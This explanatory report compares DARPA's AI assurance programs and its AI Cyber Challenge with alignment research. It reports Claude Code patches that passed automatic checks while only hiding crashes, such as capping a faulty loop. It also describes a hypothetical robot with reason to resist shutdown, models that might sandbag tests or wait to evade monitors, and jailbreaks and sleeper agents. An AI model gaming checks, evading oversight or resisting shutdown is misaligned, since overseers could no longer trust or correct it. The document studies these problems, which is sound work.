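# DARPA and the AI alignment and safety field

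## How do DARPA's trustworthy-AI programs compare with alignment research?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military agency that pays outside teams to do high-risk research for national security. Since 2017 it has funded a series of programs to make AI systems easier to understand, harder to fool and safer to rely on. Over roughly the same years, another group of researchers, mostly at universities, nonprofits and AI companies, took up AI alignment. This is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems become very capable.

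DARPA's trustworthy-AI programs and alignment research use many of the same methods. The main difference is that DARPA's programs have usually taken the goal as given and tested whether a system meets it reliably, while alignment researchers also ask whether the system has the right goal.

### How DARPA runs a program

A DARPA program manager, who serves a fixed term of a few years, picks a problem, writes a call for proposals, chooses the teams and runs the work. DARPA uses the term "performers" for the universities and companies it pays.

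In its 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA asked, for example, for mathematical methods to predict how well a generative AI model will do on tasks nobody has yet tested. It planned two 18-month phases and set a target of predicting performance on individual problems to within 5% of the measured value. Some teams would derive the methods and others would test them, and no organization could do both. DARPA ruled out proposals that offered mainly incremental improvement.

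The US defense budget separates basic research (coded 6.1) from applied research (6.2), which works toward a particular military need. A basic research program can succeed even if no military unit ever uses the theory and prototype software it produces. A problem still needs a measurement and an end date to fit either kind of DARPA program. Several of the central problems in alignment lack both.

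### What alignment researchers study

The oldest worry in alignment research is goal misspecification, where a developer writes an objective, or supplies examples of good behavior, that captures the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization is subtler. The training signal is fine, but the system learns a different goal that also fits it, then competently pursues that goal in a new situation. Researchers also study deception, where a model behaves well because it expects people to check, and how to oversee systems more capable than their overseers, since people cannot easily grade work they could not do or follow.

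Francis Rhys Ward worked in a program on assuring autonomous systems before moving to research on how AI can learn human values. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Ward described two fields that both used the phrase "AI safety". In one, safety engineers set requirements for a real system and gather evidence that it meets them. Ward included DARPA's Assured Autonomy program in this field. The other began with smarter-than-human AI and foundational questions about the goals of powerful agents. Ward borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

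This is one researcher's early sketch. But Ward also described how researchers at the AI company DeepMind divided the subject into specification (getting the goal right), robustness (coping with disturbances), and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation). These categories are useful for sorting DARPA's programs. Nearly everything DARPA funded in this area falls under robustness or assurance.

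### Explainable AI (XAI)

DARPA launched its four-year Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program in May 2017. Neural networks had become the most accurate systems for many tasks, but their users could not tell why they gave particular answers. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha had in mind an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from software and must decide whether to pass it on. Gunning managed the program, and Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory.

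Eleven teams built systems, and they took three approaches. Some altered deep networks so that they learned features a person could name. Some chose models with a readable structure. Others treated the model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

The evaluation was unusual in that each team had to run experiments in which people did a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not explain itself. The experimenters measured users' satisfaction, their task performance, whether they could predict what the system would do next, and whether they trusted it when they should and doubted it otherwise.

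Early results were encouraging but limited. SRI International's first studies found that users answered questions about images substantially better when given explanations. Rutgers University's team explained a model by showing people the few examples that best represented its inference, and those people then reasoned about the model more accurately. After one year, Gunning and Aha concluded only that all three routes deserved more work. According to DARPA's *XAI* page, the program was to end with a library of software modules for later developers.

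Later work gives reasons for caution about explanations in general. In a study described on AIhub (2023), researchers working with Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University showed people highlights from popular explanation methods during a task that stood in for matching papers to reviewers. Participants made statistically worse decisions with the highlights, although most found them helpful. Few researchers run the tests that would reveal such an effect. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on a review of 18,254 papers about explainable AI, of which only 126 (0.7%) had validated their methods with real people. DARPA's insistence on human experiments compares well with that record.

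The alignment agenda closest to XAI is interpretability, research that explains a model's behavior, often by studying its internal workings. Some XAI teams studied those workings with methods that interpretability researchers still use. Raytheon BBN Technologies matched individual neurons in image networks to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could justify calling something a bicycle. Charles River Analytics probed networks for concepts people would recognize, then included or removed those concepts to see how the output changed.

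DARPA's XAI program and alignment research use different tests of success. In XAI, an explanation worked if it helped the user. Alignment researchers need it to be true of the model, because they worry about models that give wrong accounts of themselves. The team at the University of California, Berkeley proposed explanations that drew on a model of the user's beliefs. A well-meaning system could use this ability to teach well, but a system with other goals could use it to find out what the user will accept, and a satisfaction survey would not distinguish the two. DARPA also measured whether users could predict the system's behavior, which might catch some of these cases if the experiment happened to include situations where the explanation fails.

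### Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)

"Deception" in this program's name refers to people deceiving machines. DARPA (2019) launched GARD with the example of a stop sign that someone had visually altered. A human driver would still read it correctly, but a self-driving car's software misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Researchers had proposed dozens of such attacks and dozens of defenses, but according to DARPA's *GARD* page, most defenses stopped only the particular attack they were designed for. DARPA wanted a theory of why the weakness exists and defenses that work against broad classes of attack. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team in a four-year effort.

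To test defenses, GARD researchers built Armory, a virtual testbed that runs attacks against them in realistic scenarios and lets other researchers repeat the tests. DARPA (2021) publicized the program's evaluation tools, giving outsiders a common way to check claimed defenses, which the field had lacked. The tools also include IBM's toolbox of attacks and defenses, a dataset of physical patches that fool object detectors, and Google Research's examples of common defensive ideas for others to study. These tools are GARD's clearest result, but they do not include a general defense.

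Alignment researchers meet the same problem in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They too train models on attacks in order to harden them. The standard way to write the aim of such training is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

An attacker adds a change *δ*, of size at most *ε*, to an input *x* with label *y*, chosen to make the classifier's loss *L* as large as possible. Training then adjusts the settings *θ* of the classifier *f* to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

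A classifier can do this perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants software to pick out badly injured patients for immediate treatment. Each patient has a severity score and a noise score, which measures how much noise they are making, and anyone with a severity score above 5 should be treated first. The developers take their labels from old records of whom the staff treated first, but the staff had chosen the loudest patients. The software therefore learns to prioritize anyone with a noise score above 5. An attacker may shift either score by up to 2 points, so *ε* = 2, and the loss is 0 if the software's output matches the label and 1 if it doesn't.

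| Patient | Severity | Noise | Label in the records | Noise after the worst attack | Software's answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | wait | 4 | wait | first |
| B | 8 | 8 | first | 6 | first | first |
| C | 2 | 9 | first | 7 | first | wait |
| D | 1 | 1 | wait | 3 | wait | wait |

No permitted attack pushes any patient's noise score across 5. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for all four patients, and no classifier can do better. Yet even without an attacker, the software is wrong about half the patients, and it places patient A, the most badly injured, behind patient C, who is hardly hurt.

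The rule the hospital wanted, severity above 5, resists the same attacks just as well. But it disagrees with the records on A and C, so its worst-case loss is 1/2 and robust training would reject it.

Now suppose the records had covered only patients B and D. Every label would then be correct, and both rules would score a perfect 0, so the formula would not favor either one. We could tell which rule the software had learned only when a patient like A arrived. This is a simple example of goal misgeneralization. Robustness is still worth having, since a model with the right goal is of limited use if anyone can get it to do something else. But the formula takes *y* as given, and much of alignment research is about where *y* comes from and which other rules would have fitted it.

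### Assured Autonomy

In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles and other machines that contain learned components (DARPA, 2017). Safety engineers traditionally certify a system before use, assuming it will not change afterwards. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, that assumption fails for systems that learn, so the agency proposed "continual assurance" instead. Under this approach, engineers would give a provisional guarantee at design time, then monitor and update it while the machine operates. Such a guarantee traditionally takes the form of an assurance case, which DARPA described to prospective bidders as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence.

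The first phase took 18 months. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests on three vehicles. On a small Boeing test aircraft, run-time monitors detected an obstacle during taxiing and triggered a routine that steered the aircraft around it. When the experimenters obscured the camera feed, the monitors detected this too and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

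For a military ground vehicle, HRL Laboratories wrote computer-checked safety proofs about a mathematical model of the learned components. It also used a monitor to measure how far the real vehicle strayed from that model. This combination is sensible because the proofs apply to the vehicle only while it matches the model. In the third test, an undersea vehicle inspected structures on the seafloor without a prior map. Program manager Sandeep Neema said important work remained before any of this was ready for real use. In May 2022, *Assured Autonomy*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), still listed the program as a DARPA project.

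This is the closest DARPA-funded work in these years to what alignment researchers call AI control, which means safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned. (DARPA uses "AI control" more broadly, for techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent.) Both approaches put a monitor around a component that nobody fully trusts and keep a safe fallback ready. Alignment researchers have also borrowed the assurance case, which they usually call a "safety case".

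DARPA's programs and AI control research differ in the kinds of failure their monitors must catch. A vision network on a taxiing aircraft fails because fog or a covered lens takes it outside its training data, not because it is trying to evade the monitor. Control researchers plan for a model that may understand the monitor and wait for a chance to evade it, so a good record in ordinary operation is weaker evidence of safety. The aircraft engineers also had the advantage that a computer can check their requirements, which were to stay on the centerline and not hit anything.

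### Later assurance work: AIQ and CLARA

DARPA moved its assurance work to generative models with Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which began with the 2024 call for predictions within 5%. On its *AIQ* page, the agency objects that current tests resemble quizzes for people and that a model may answer differently after a simple rewording. It wants mathematical guarantees about when a capability will appear and when it will not. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to test the program's methods. Alignment researchers who evaluate models for dangerous capabilities would welcome the guarantees DARPA wants, but they also face the problem that a model might recognize a test and perform below its ability, which would make its scores a poor basis for prediction.

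CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, dates from February 2026. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) page criticizes the industry for tacking logical components onto a large language model, and proposes building machine learning and logical reasoning together so that each conclusion comes with a proof. Each project can receive up to $2 million over two years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA (2026) moved the expected start to June 22. Program manager Benjamin Grosof classed the work as basic research, and his *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) listed "robustly follows intent" among the possible future benefits. A minority of alignment researchers likewise want proofs of safety before deployment.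 As an example of a built-in rule, Grosof said that a weapon system should not target anything too close to a school bus. A proof can show that a decision obeys that rule, but people still have to define "too close".

### In the Moment (ITM)

One DARPA program, In the Moment (ITM), does address whose goals a system should follow, and its managers call the answer "alignment". DARPA (2022) announced ITM for decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as whom a medic should treat first when there are too many casualties. Because experienced people disagree about such cases, program manager Matt Turek proposed grading a machine against a person instead of an answer key. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a numerical score for how closely an algorithm matches the decision-making attributes of a trusted human. Turek defined trust as willingness to hand the decision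 over. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA's hypothesis is that a better match makes a particular human more willing to do so.

The work began with military triage. DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure people's attributes, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the decision-makers. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024), which DARPA funded, introduces a set of triage scenarios whose answers reflect six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. In a scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has more serious injuries than another patient, and an unadjusted model treats the thief first for that reason. A decision-maker that gives weight to moral desert has a reason to choose the other patient.

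Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which a language model only scores how strongly each available option expresses each attribute. The decision is then made by ordinary arithmetic, which picks the option whose scores are closest to the target person's.

The program's evaluators tested the idea on 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that participants preferred an aligned decision-maker to an unadjusted one in 85% of forced choices. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the program's second phase, up from 60% in the first. Alignment was much more weakly linked to rated trust, with a correlation of about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Both results can be true because even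 a slight preference can decide a forced choice.

McVay and colleagues contrast ITM with "universal and static" alignment, by which they mean fitting every system to one fixed set of values. That describes some alignment research, but not pluralistic alignment, the agenda closest to ITM, whose researchers also want models that can adapt to people with different values. Kitware and its university partners have published on pluralistic alignment, so the two communities overlap there. When ITM launched, VentureBeat compared it to OpenAI's early work on getting language models to do what people want.

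Still, ITM's score measures how similar two sets of choices are. One attribute in the military study was "affiliation focus", the tendency to favor casualties from one's own unit. A system can score well by matching a medic's favoritism, though the medic, the army and the patients might all prefer that it did not. Alignment with intended goals would require asking what the medic endorses on reflection, as well as what the medic does. The score also covers only the scenarios in the test. Two decision-makers can agree on all of them for different reasons and then disagree on the next one, as the two hospital rules did. And because DARPA counts willingness to delegate as success, a system that was merely persuasive could succeed.

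These limits mattered less while medics were comparing answers to prepared scenarios. DARPA originally planned a second phase on mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 extends the work to cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop, where the system must trade off several attributes that may conflict.

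## What did frontier AI companies contribute to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge?

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition in which teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. These were called cyber reasoning systems. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft supplied AI models, credits to pay for using them, and advice. Their partnership with DARPA focused on the security of ordinary software, not the safety of the models.

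### How the competition worked

The challenge aimed to protect the code that runs the internet and critical infrastructure, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023). Much of that code is open source, so anyone can read it, but few people are paid to maintain it. The health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

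Forty-two teams entered. A semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven, and each finalist received $2 million. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the teams' code and the organizers' records. The paper's co-authors include members of three finalist teams, including the winner, and staff of the contractor that ran the event. The scored round lasted about 143 hours. The organizers took real programs, such as the network analyzer Wireshark, and planted flaws modeled on past ones.

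For each task, the organizers sent a system either a whole codebase or a recent change to one. Most systems then searched for flaws in two ways. They used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and they had a language model read the code, guess where a flaw might be and write an input to trigger it. An input that made the program crash or misbehave served as proof of the flaw.

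Next, a language model wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again. Systems also had to judge which bug reports from other tools were correct, and group the proof, patch and report for the same flaw.

A proof earned 1 to 2 points, a patch 3 to 6, and a correct verdict on a bug report 0.5 to 1. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. A correct grouping could add 7 points and a wrong one could cost 7, since a false link wastes a maintainer's time. The organizers also multiplied each team's score on a challenge by a factor for accuracy. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula

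$$1-(1-r)^4$$

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were correct. Suppose a team earned 8 points for an immediate proof and patch, but also sent two wrong submissions. Then *r* = 1/2, the multiplier is 15/16, and the team keeps 7.5 points. A few wrong guesses therefore cost little, but a flood of them could change the ranking. Theori, a security company, lost second place this way after fewer than a third of its patches proved correct.

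### What each company gave

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists what the companies donated. DARPA (2025) had earlier put Microsoft's semifinal credits at $5,000 per team, the same as the other companies'. The last column of the table below totals the spending that Zhang and colleagues report for each team.

| Company | Semifinal credits per team | Credits for the final | Other help | Teams' spending on its models in the scored round |
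|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5,000 | $350,000 | Technical support | About $55,000 |
| Google | $5,000 | $350,000 | Technical support, help with competition design | About $5,000 |
| OpenAI | $5,000 | $350,000 | Technical support | About $20,000 |
| Microsoft | $5,000 (Azure cloud) | None listed | Expert advice to organizers and teams | None listed |

Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported a higher figure than DARPA's, with each of the four companies giving over $1 million in model credits. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) gives the same figure as DARPA, $350,000 each from three of them. DARPA's figure is more reliable because it comes with a breakdown of $50,000 for each of seven teams. Even if all 42 original teams had received the semifinal credits, each company's total would have been only $560,000. The larger number may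 be a misreading of the three companies' combined gift of $1.05 million for the final, or it may come from Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, which promised semifinal credits of "up to $1 million in total".

Zhang and colleagues report that each team had $50,000 in model credits, whereas DARPA's breakdown implies $150,000, or $50,000 from each of three companies. Most likely, DARPA counted credits for the whole development period and the study counted each team's budget for the scored round, but this explanation appears in neither source. No team came close to using up its $50,000 in that round. The teams did most of their experimenting beforehand, and the winners used more than 100 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on one OpenAI model over the two years, according to Microsoft's *From research to reality*.

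Google's engineering help may have mattered more than its credits. Its security engineers and the team behind OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source projects, helped design the challenges. Google's *Hacking for Defenders* (2024) describes how they also built a simple cyber reasoning system to try DARPA's sample task. Hours of fuzzing failed to find the flaw in the Linux sample unless the engineers supplied inputs already close to the answer. They suggested asking a language model to write such inputs, and six of the seven finalists later did this. The organizers also built the final on OSS-Fuzz, after teams had spent too much effort in the semifinal adapting their systems to each project.

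### What the systems achieved

The organizers planted 63 flaws in the final. The seven systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Early reports gave lower rates for the final because DARPA first said there were 70 planted flaws. The corrected page still says in one place that 68% of the flaws identified were patched, but 43 out of 54 is 80%.

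DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, with patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 candidate flaws, not all of which were security problems. For example, one project tells users that its software may throw errors on bad documents, so those errors do not count as flaws.

The average cost of about $152 per task is the cost of any one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a grouping, according to the DARPA program manager in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney). Some headlines wrongly presented it as the price of a repair. Theori spent the least per patched flaw. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, it spent $31,800 and produced about 20 correct patches, or roughly $1,600 each including the cost of searching for flaws, which is still cheap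 for security work.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 393 points. The security firm Trail of Bits came second with 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, since Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout and others stopped. Trail of Bits and Theori both faded midway, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

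To see how hard the tasks were, the researchers ran some standard tools on them afterwards. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, correctly patched 33 when given the proofs. A system that reliably did only this would have finished in the top three. Language models helped mainly where a flaw lay in a recent code change or where only an elaborately formatted input could reach it. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing alone missed.

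### AI for security and the safety of AI

The companies gave security reasons for joining. Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, said on AIxCC's *Anthropic* page that language models were going to "unlock vulnerability discovery". On AIxCC's *Google* page, Royal Hansen, who runs privacy, safety and security engineering, cited the company's use of AI to protect Gmail and its own networks. In *Microsoft AI Powering DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (2024), Microsoft's William Chappell pointed to attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine. OpenAI similarly justified a later $10 million grant to defenders by saying that all developers should benefit from its models' security abilities. None of the companies mentioned alignment in these statements, and the teams Google named were its security teams.

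The White House presented the competition alongside the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made a month earlier to manage AI's risks. AIxCC counts as AI safety work if the field includes preparing for people to misuse AI, since cheap automated hacking is one of the likelier misuses. Secure software could also help with AI control in the narrow sense, because a model trying to escape its restrictions would have fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. But no team earned points for showing that its language model was honest or had the right goal.

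The competition came closest to alignment by accident, in the researchers' later tests. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human experts rejected 20 of them. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. For instance, the agent might cap the number of repetitions in an infinite loop and leave the faulty logic in place. The checks measured something slightly different from what the programmers wanted. Reviewing the patches was also laborious. The model charges for this experiment came to about $120, while the human review took a week of someone's time. Alignment researchers expect this problem to get worse as AI systems take on work that fewer people can check.

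### The systems in 2026

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By the end of that effort in March 2026, teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All seven teams had agreed to publish their systems as open source. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two projects from the competition. One, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had fixed 36 of those flaws by the time Woeste wrote.

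Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find flaws. The former finalists were less impressed. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 running Claude on its code and get little of use. The finalists presented their own tools as much cheaper.

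The finalists have an interest in saying so, and they offered no side-by-side test. Their tools also run on language models, and Anthropic and OpenAI received 94% of the model spending in the final. The finalists can fairly claim that good surrounding software gets more out of a given model, and a later result supports this. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, moved to Microsoft with several teammates and built a system called MDASH, using lessons from the competition. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* reports that MDASH, running GPT-5.4 and a small specialized model, scored 96% on a security benchmark called CyberGym. It beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at nearly half the computing cost.

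Other companies continued the work without DARPA. OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, pairing its models with human researchers who check each finding before a maintainer sees it. The first five days led to dozens of accepted fixes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, a hundred times what it gave for the AIxCC final.

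### Do attackers benefit too?

The finalists' code is free to download, so criminals can use the same systems as software maintainers to find flaws. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could give attackers an advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the systems to produce attacks automatically.

They, including the organizers among them, reply that these systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can close holes before attackers use them. DARPA encouraged repairs by giving patches three times as much weight in the scoring as finding flaws. The organizers also reported real flaws to maintainers privately and withheld the details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. But an attacker who downloads a system can leave out the part that writes patches.

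The reply therefore depends on how quickly people install the fixes. The record so far is encouraging for widely used open-source projects but weaker for hospitals and utilities, which the competition was meant to help. An ARPA-H official told Infosecurity Magazine that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. At that pace, a patch produced in 45 minutes does little for a hospital. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organizations by 2026, and Nighswander blamed red tape and reluctance to adopt new technology.

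Kim's group at Microsoft is now working to automate the next step, turning a crash into a working attack that takes control of a program. Kim argues that this helps defenders because a real attack is the best test of whether a patch holds. But an attacker with the same tool could use its output immediately, while a defender would still have to get the patch installed.

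## Who has worked with both DARPA and the alignment field?

Frontier AI companies supported DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge through their security teams, not their alignment researchers. DARPA's links with the alignment field are weaker. A former head of one of its offices now runs a British agency that funds AI safety research, and DARPA has paid for some work closely related to alignment. In 2026 it also funded AICRAFT, a small project that invited alignment researchers to test their own ideas.

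### Kathleen Fisher and Safeguarded AI

Kathleen Fisher was a DARPA program manager from 2011 to 2014. She returned in 2021 and took charge of the Information Innovation Office in May 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher*. She still held that post in August 2025, when Sabin (2025) quoted her on the results of AIxCC in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. After working at the research institute RAND, she became chief executive of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in February 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million program to provide mathematical guarantees about AI systems' outputs.

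Formal verification connects Fisher's DARPA work to this program. Engineers write down exactly what a piece of software must do, then construct a proof that it does so for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. During her first period at DARPA, she started High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which applied this method to military machines. In 2014, two test pilots flew a Boeing helicopter while skilled hackers tried and failed to take control of it. The verified software in HACMS included the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do.

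Safeguarded AI began in 2024, before Fisher arrived, so her appointment does not explain it. But David Dalrymple, who then ran the program, cited HACMS in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) as evidence that verified software can be secure in practice. His successor, Ammann, agrees in *Safeguarded AI*, but says the effort of writing proofs has scaled badly to larger systems. ARIA is betting that AI agents can do most of that work.

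Proofs are attractive for alignment because a small program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. Dalrymple argued that a proof checker would also be harder for a model in training to cheat than an ordinary test, because a proof must cover every case while a test covers only some. Requiring proofs could have caught some of the AIxCC patches that passed every automatic check but left the underlying flaw in place.

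It would have caught them only if someone had specified the right behavior. Ammann suggests that a specification could limit how much an AI's plan raises the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. For a power grid, the specification might let a plan add at most one in a million to the chance of a blackout. The proof then depends on an accurate mathematical model of the grid, and on blackouts being the harm that matters. Ammann accepts that people would have to trust the specification and its assumptions instead, and part of the program aims to help people audit them. A proof could have certified the hospital software that put noisy patients first, if its specification had come from the same misleading records.

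ARIA has also given up the program's most ambitious goal, which was to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each output against agreed safety limits. By May 2026 Ammann thought such an agreement less likely and made cybersecurity the first priority. The turn toward security began before Fisher, a security specialist, took over as chief executive, though she may have encouraged it. Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as a demonstration in November 2025, under her predecessor, and he explained the change of plan by the rapid progress of frontier models. The eight security projects that ARIA now funds include work on containing AI agents, which is close to AI control in the narrow sense.

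### AE Studio's case for military funding

AICRAFT came from AE Studio, a technology consultancy with its own alignment research team. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the team has about 15 full-time staff. The team looks for promising ideas that other funders have passed over, especially methods that make a model both safer and more capable.

AE Studio's chief executive had argued for government money a year earlier, in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). Rosenblatt disputed the common belief in an "alignment tax", the idea that making a model safer must make it slower to build or less useful. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it, and companies adopted it because it made their products better.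 Rosenblatt wanted DARPA-style programs to fund many high-risk projects of this sort.

He also listed ten recent papers in support, but some are weaker evidence than others. In several, researchers only made a model more accurate, for instance by having it generate and recombine candidate answers to planning problems. That is useful, but the same method could help a model with the wrong goal plan better. Another paper was about limiting the abilities a model loses during alignment training, which presupposes an alignment tax. Rosenblatt conceded that not every technique would improve a model enough to offset that tax.

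On December 1, 2025, the Wall Street Journal published a more military version of the argument, *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025). The two AE Studio leaders pointed out that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI companies, without comparable spending on making the systems steerable. They wanted those contracts to reserve computing power for alignment problems, such as shutdown procedures that a model cannot get around and "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off.

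They also warned that China was moving faster, citing an $8.2 billion investment fund and official language about "controllable" AI. This is weak evidence, since the fund is for the AI industry in general and they gave no figure for Chinese spending on alignment.

The two articles are in tension, because if alignment makes models more competitive, companies should pay for it themselves. Rosenblatt and Berg reply that companies pursue commercial performance and leave security problems unsolved. Both points can be true of different research. Companies have a reason to pay for training that makes a chatbot more helpful, but much less reason to pay for a shutdown procedure that customers will never see. The case for DARPA money is strongest for work like the shutdown procedure, where Rosenblatt's evidence about competitive advantage helps least.

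### What AICRAFT offered

DARPA funded AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent) as a "seedling", a small project that tests whether an idea deserves more money. AE Studio hypothesized that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, because they either run experiments themselves or manage the people who do. The United States has far more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists. If a specialist could direct a team of general engineers in a couple of hours a week, the field could test many more ideas.

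AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a two-week sprint. A researcher would spend about four hours in total on an initial planning session, questions during the work and a demonstration at the end of each week, while the engineers would work at least 60 hours. AE Studio supplied computing power and access to frontier models, and paid a $1,000 stipend. Researchers with university or company jobs could take part if their employers let them sign a subcontract with AE Studio.

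Applicants had until March 27, 2026 to submit a 500-word abstract on alignment, interpretability or AI control, including what result they would look for after two weeks. AE Studio judged the proposals itself. It declined to be very specific about what would make a proposal strong, but said it wanted ideas that nobody else was likely to fund and that could matter a great deal if they worked. The best pilots could be recommended to DARPA for a three-month extension.

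Two weeks is enough to find out whether, for example, a new training method changes a small model's behavior at all. It is not enough to show that the change lasts through further training or carries over to much larger models, which is what alignment researchers most need to know. Six pilots are also very few for high-risk ideas. If each had a 10% chance of a promising result, independently of the others, the chance that all six would fail is

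$$(1-0.1)^6 \approx 0.53$$

So the project could easily produce nothing even if its way of working was sound. A fairer test would be whether the engineers gave researchers clear answers, including negative ones, faster than the researchers could have found them alone.

AE Studio's stake in AICRAFT also makes the results harder to judge. It chose the projects, supplied the engineers and promised the final reports, and it stood to gain if DARPA expanded the scheme. In its AIQ program, by contrast, DARPA barred any organization from both developing methods and testing them. Combining these roles is tolerable in a cheap first trial, but it would be a poor basis for the large government investment that AE Studio hoped would follow.

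AE Studio promised applicants a decision by late April. The names of the six researchers and the results of their sprints do not appear to be public. AE Studio advertises on its alignment page that DARPA's procurement marketplace has rated it "Awardable", a status that makes it easier for agencies to hire the company but is not a contract. The page does not mention AICRAFT.

### Was this DARPA's first contact with alignment researchers?

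AE Studio called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, once adding "to our knowledge". DARPA had funded related research before. Its XAI program paid for research on the inner workings of neural networks, and ITM paid for papers on aligning language models with particular people's values. But in both programs DARPA set the problem and then chose teams to work on it.

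AI Forge, a program DARPA runs with two other government bodies, is a harder case for AE Studio. Interpretability and AI control are among its main subjects. DARPA (2026) describes it as a forum for universities, frontier AI companies and government representatives. Marge, the program manager, writes in the letter *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) that eight frontier companies helped DARPA write the program's list of research challenges. Several frontier companies employ alignment researchers, so DARPA may well have talked to some of those researchers for the list. The letter does not date this work, so it is unclear whether the work began before AICRAFT.

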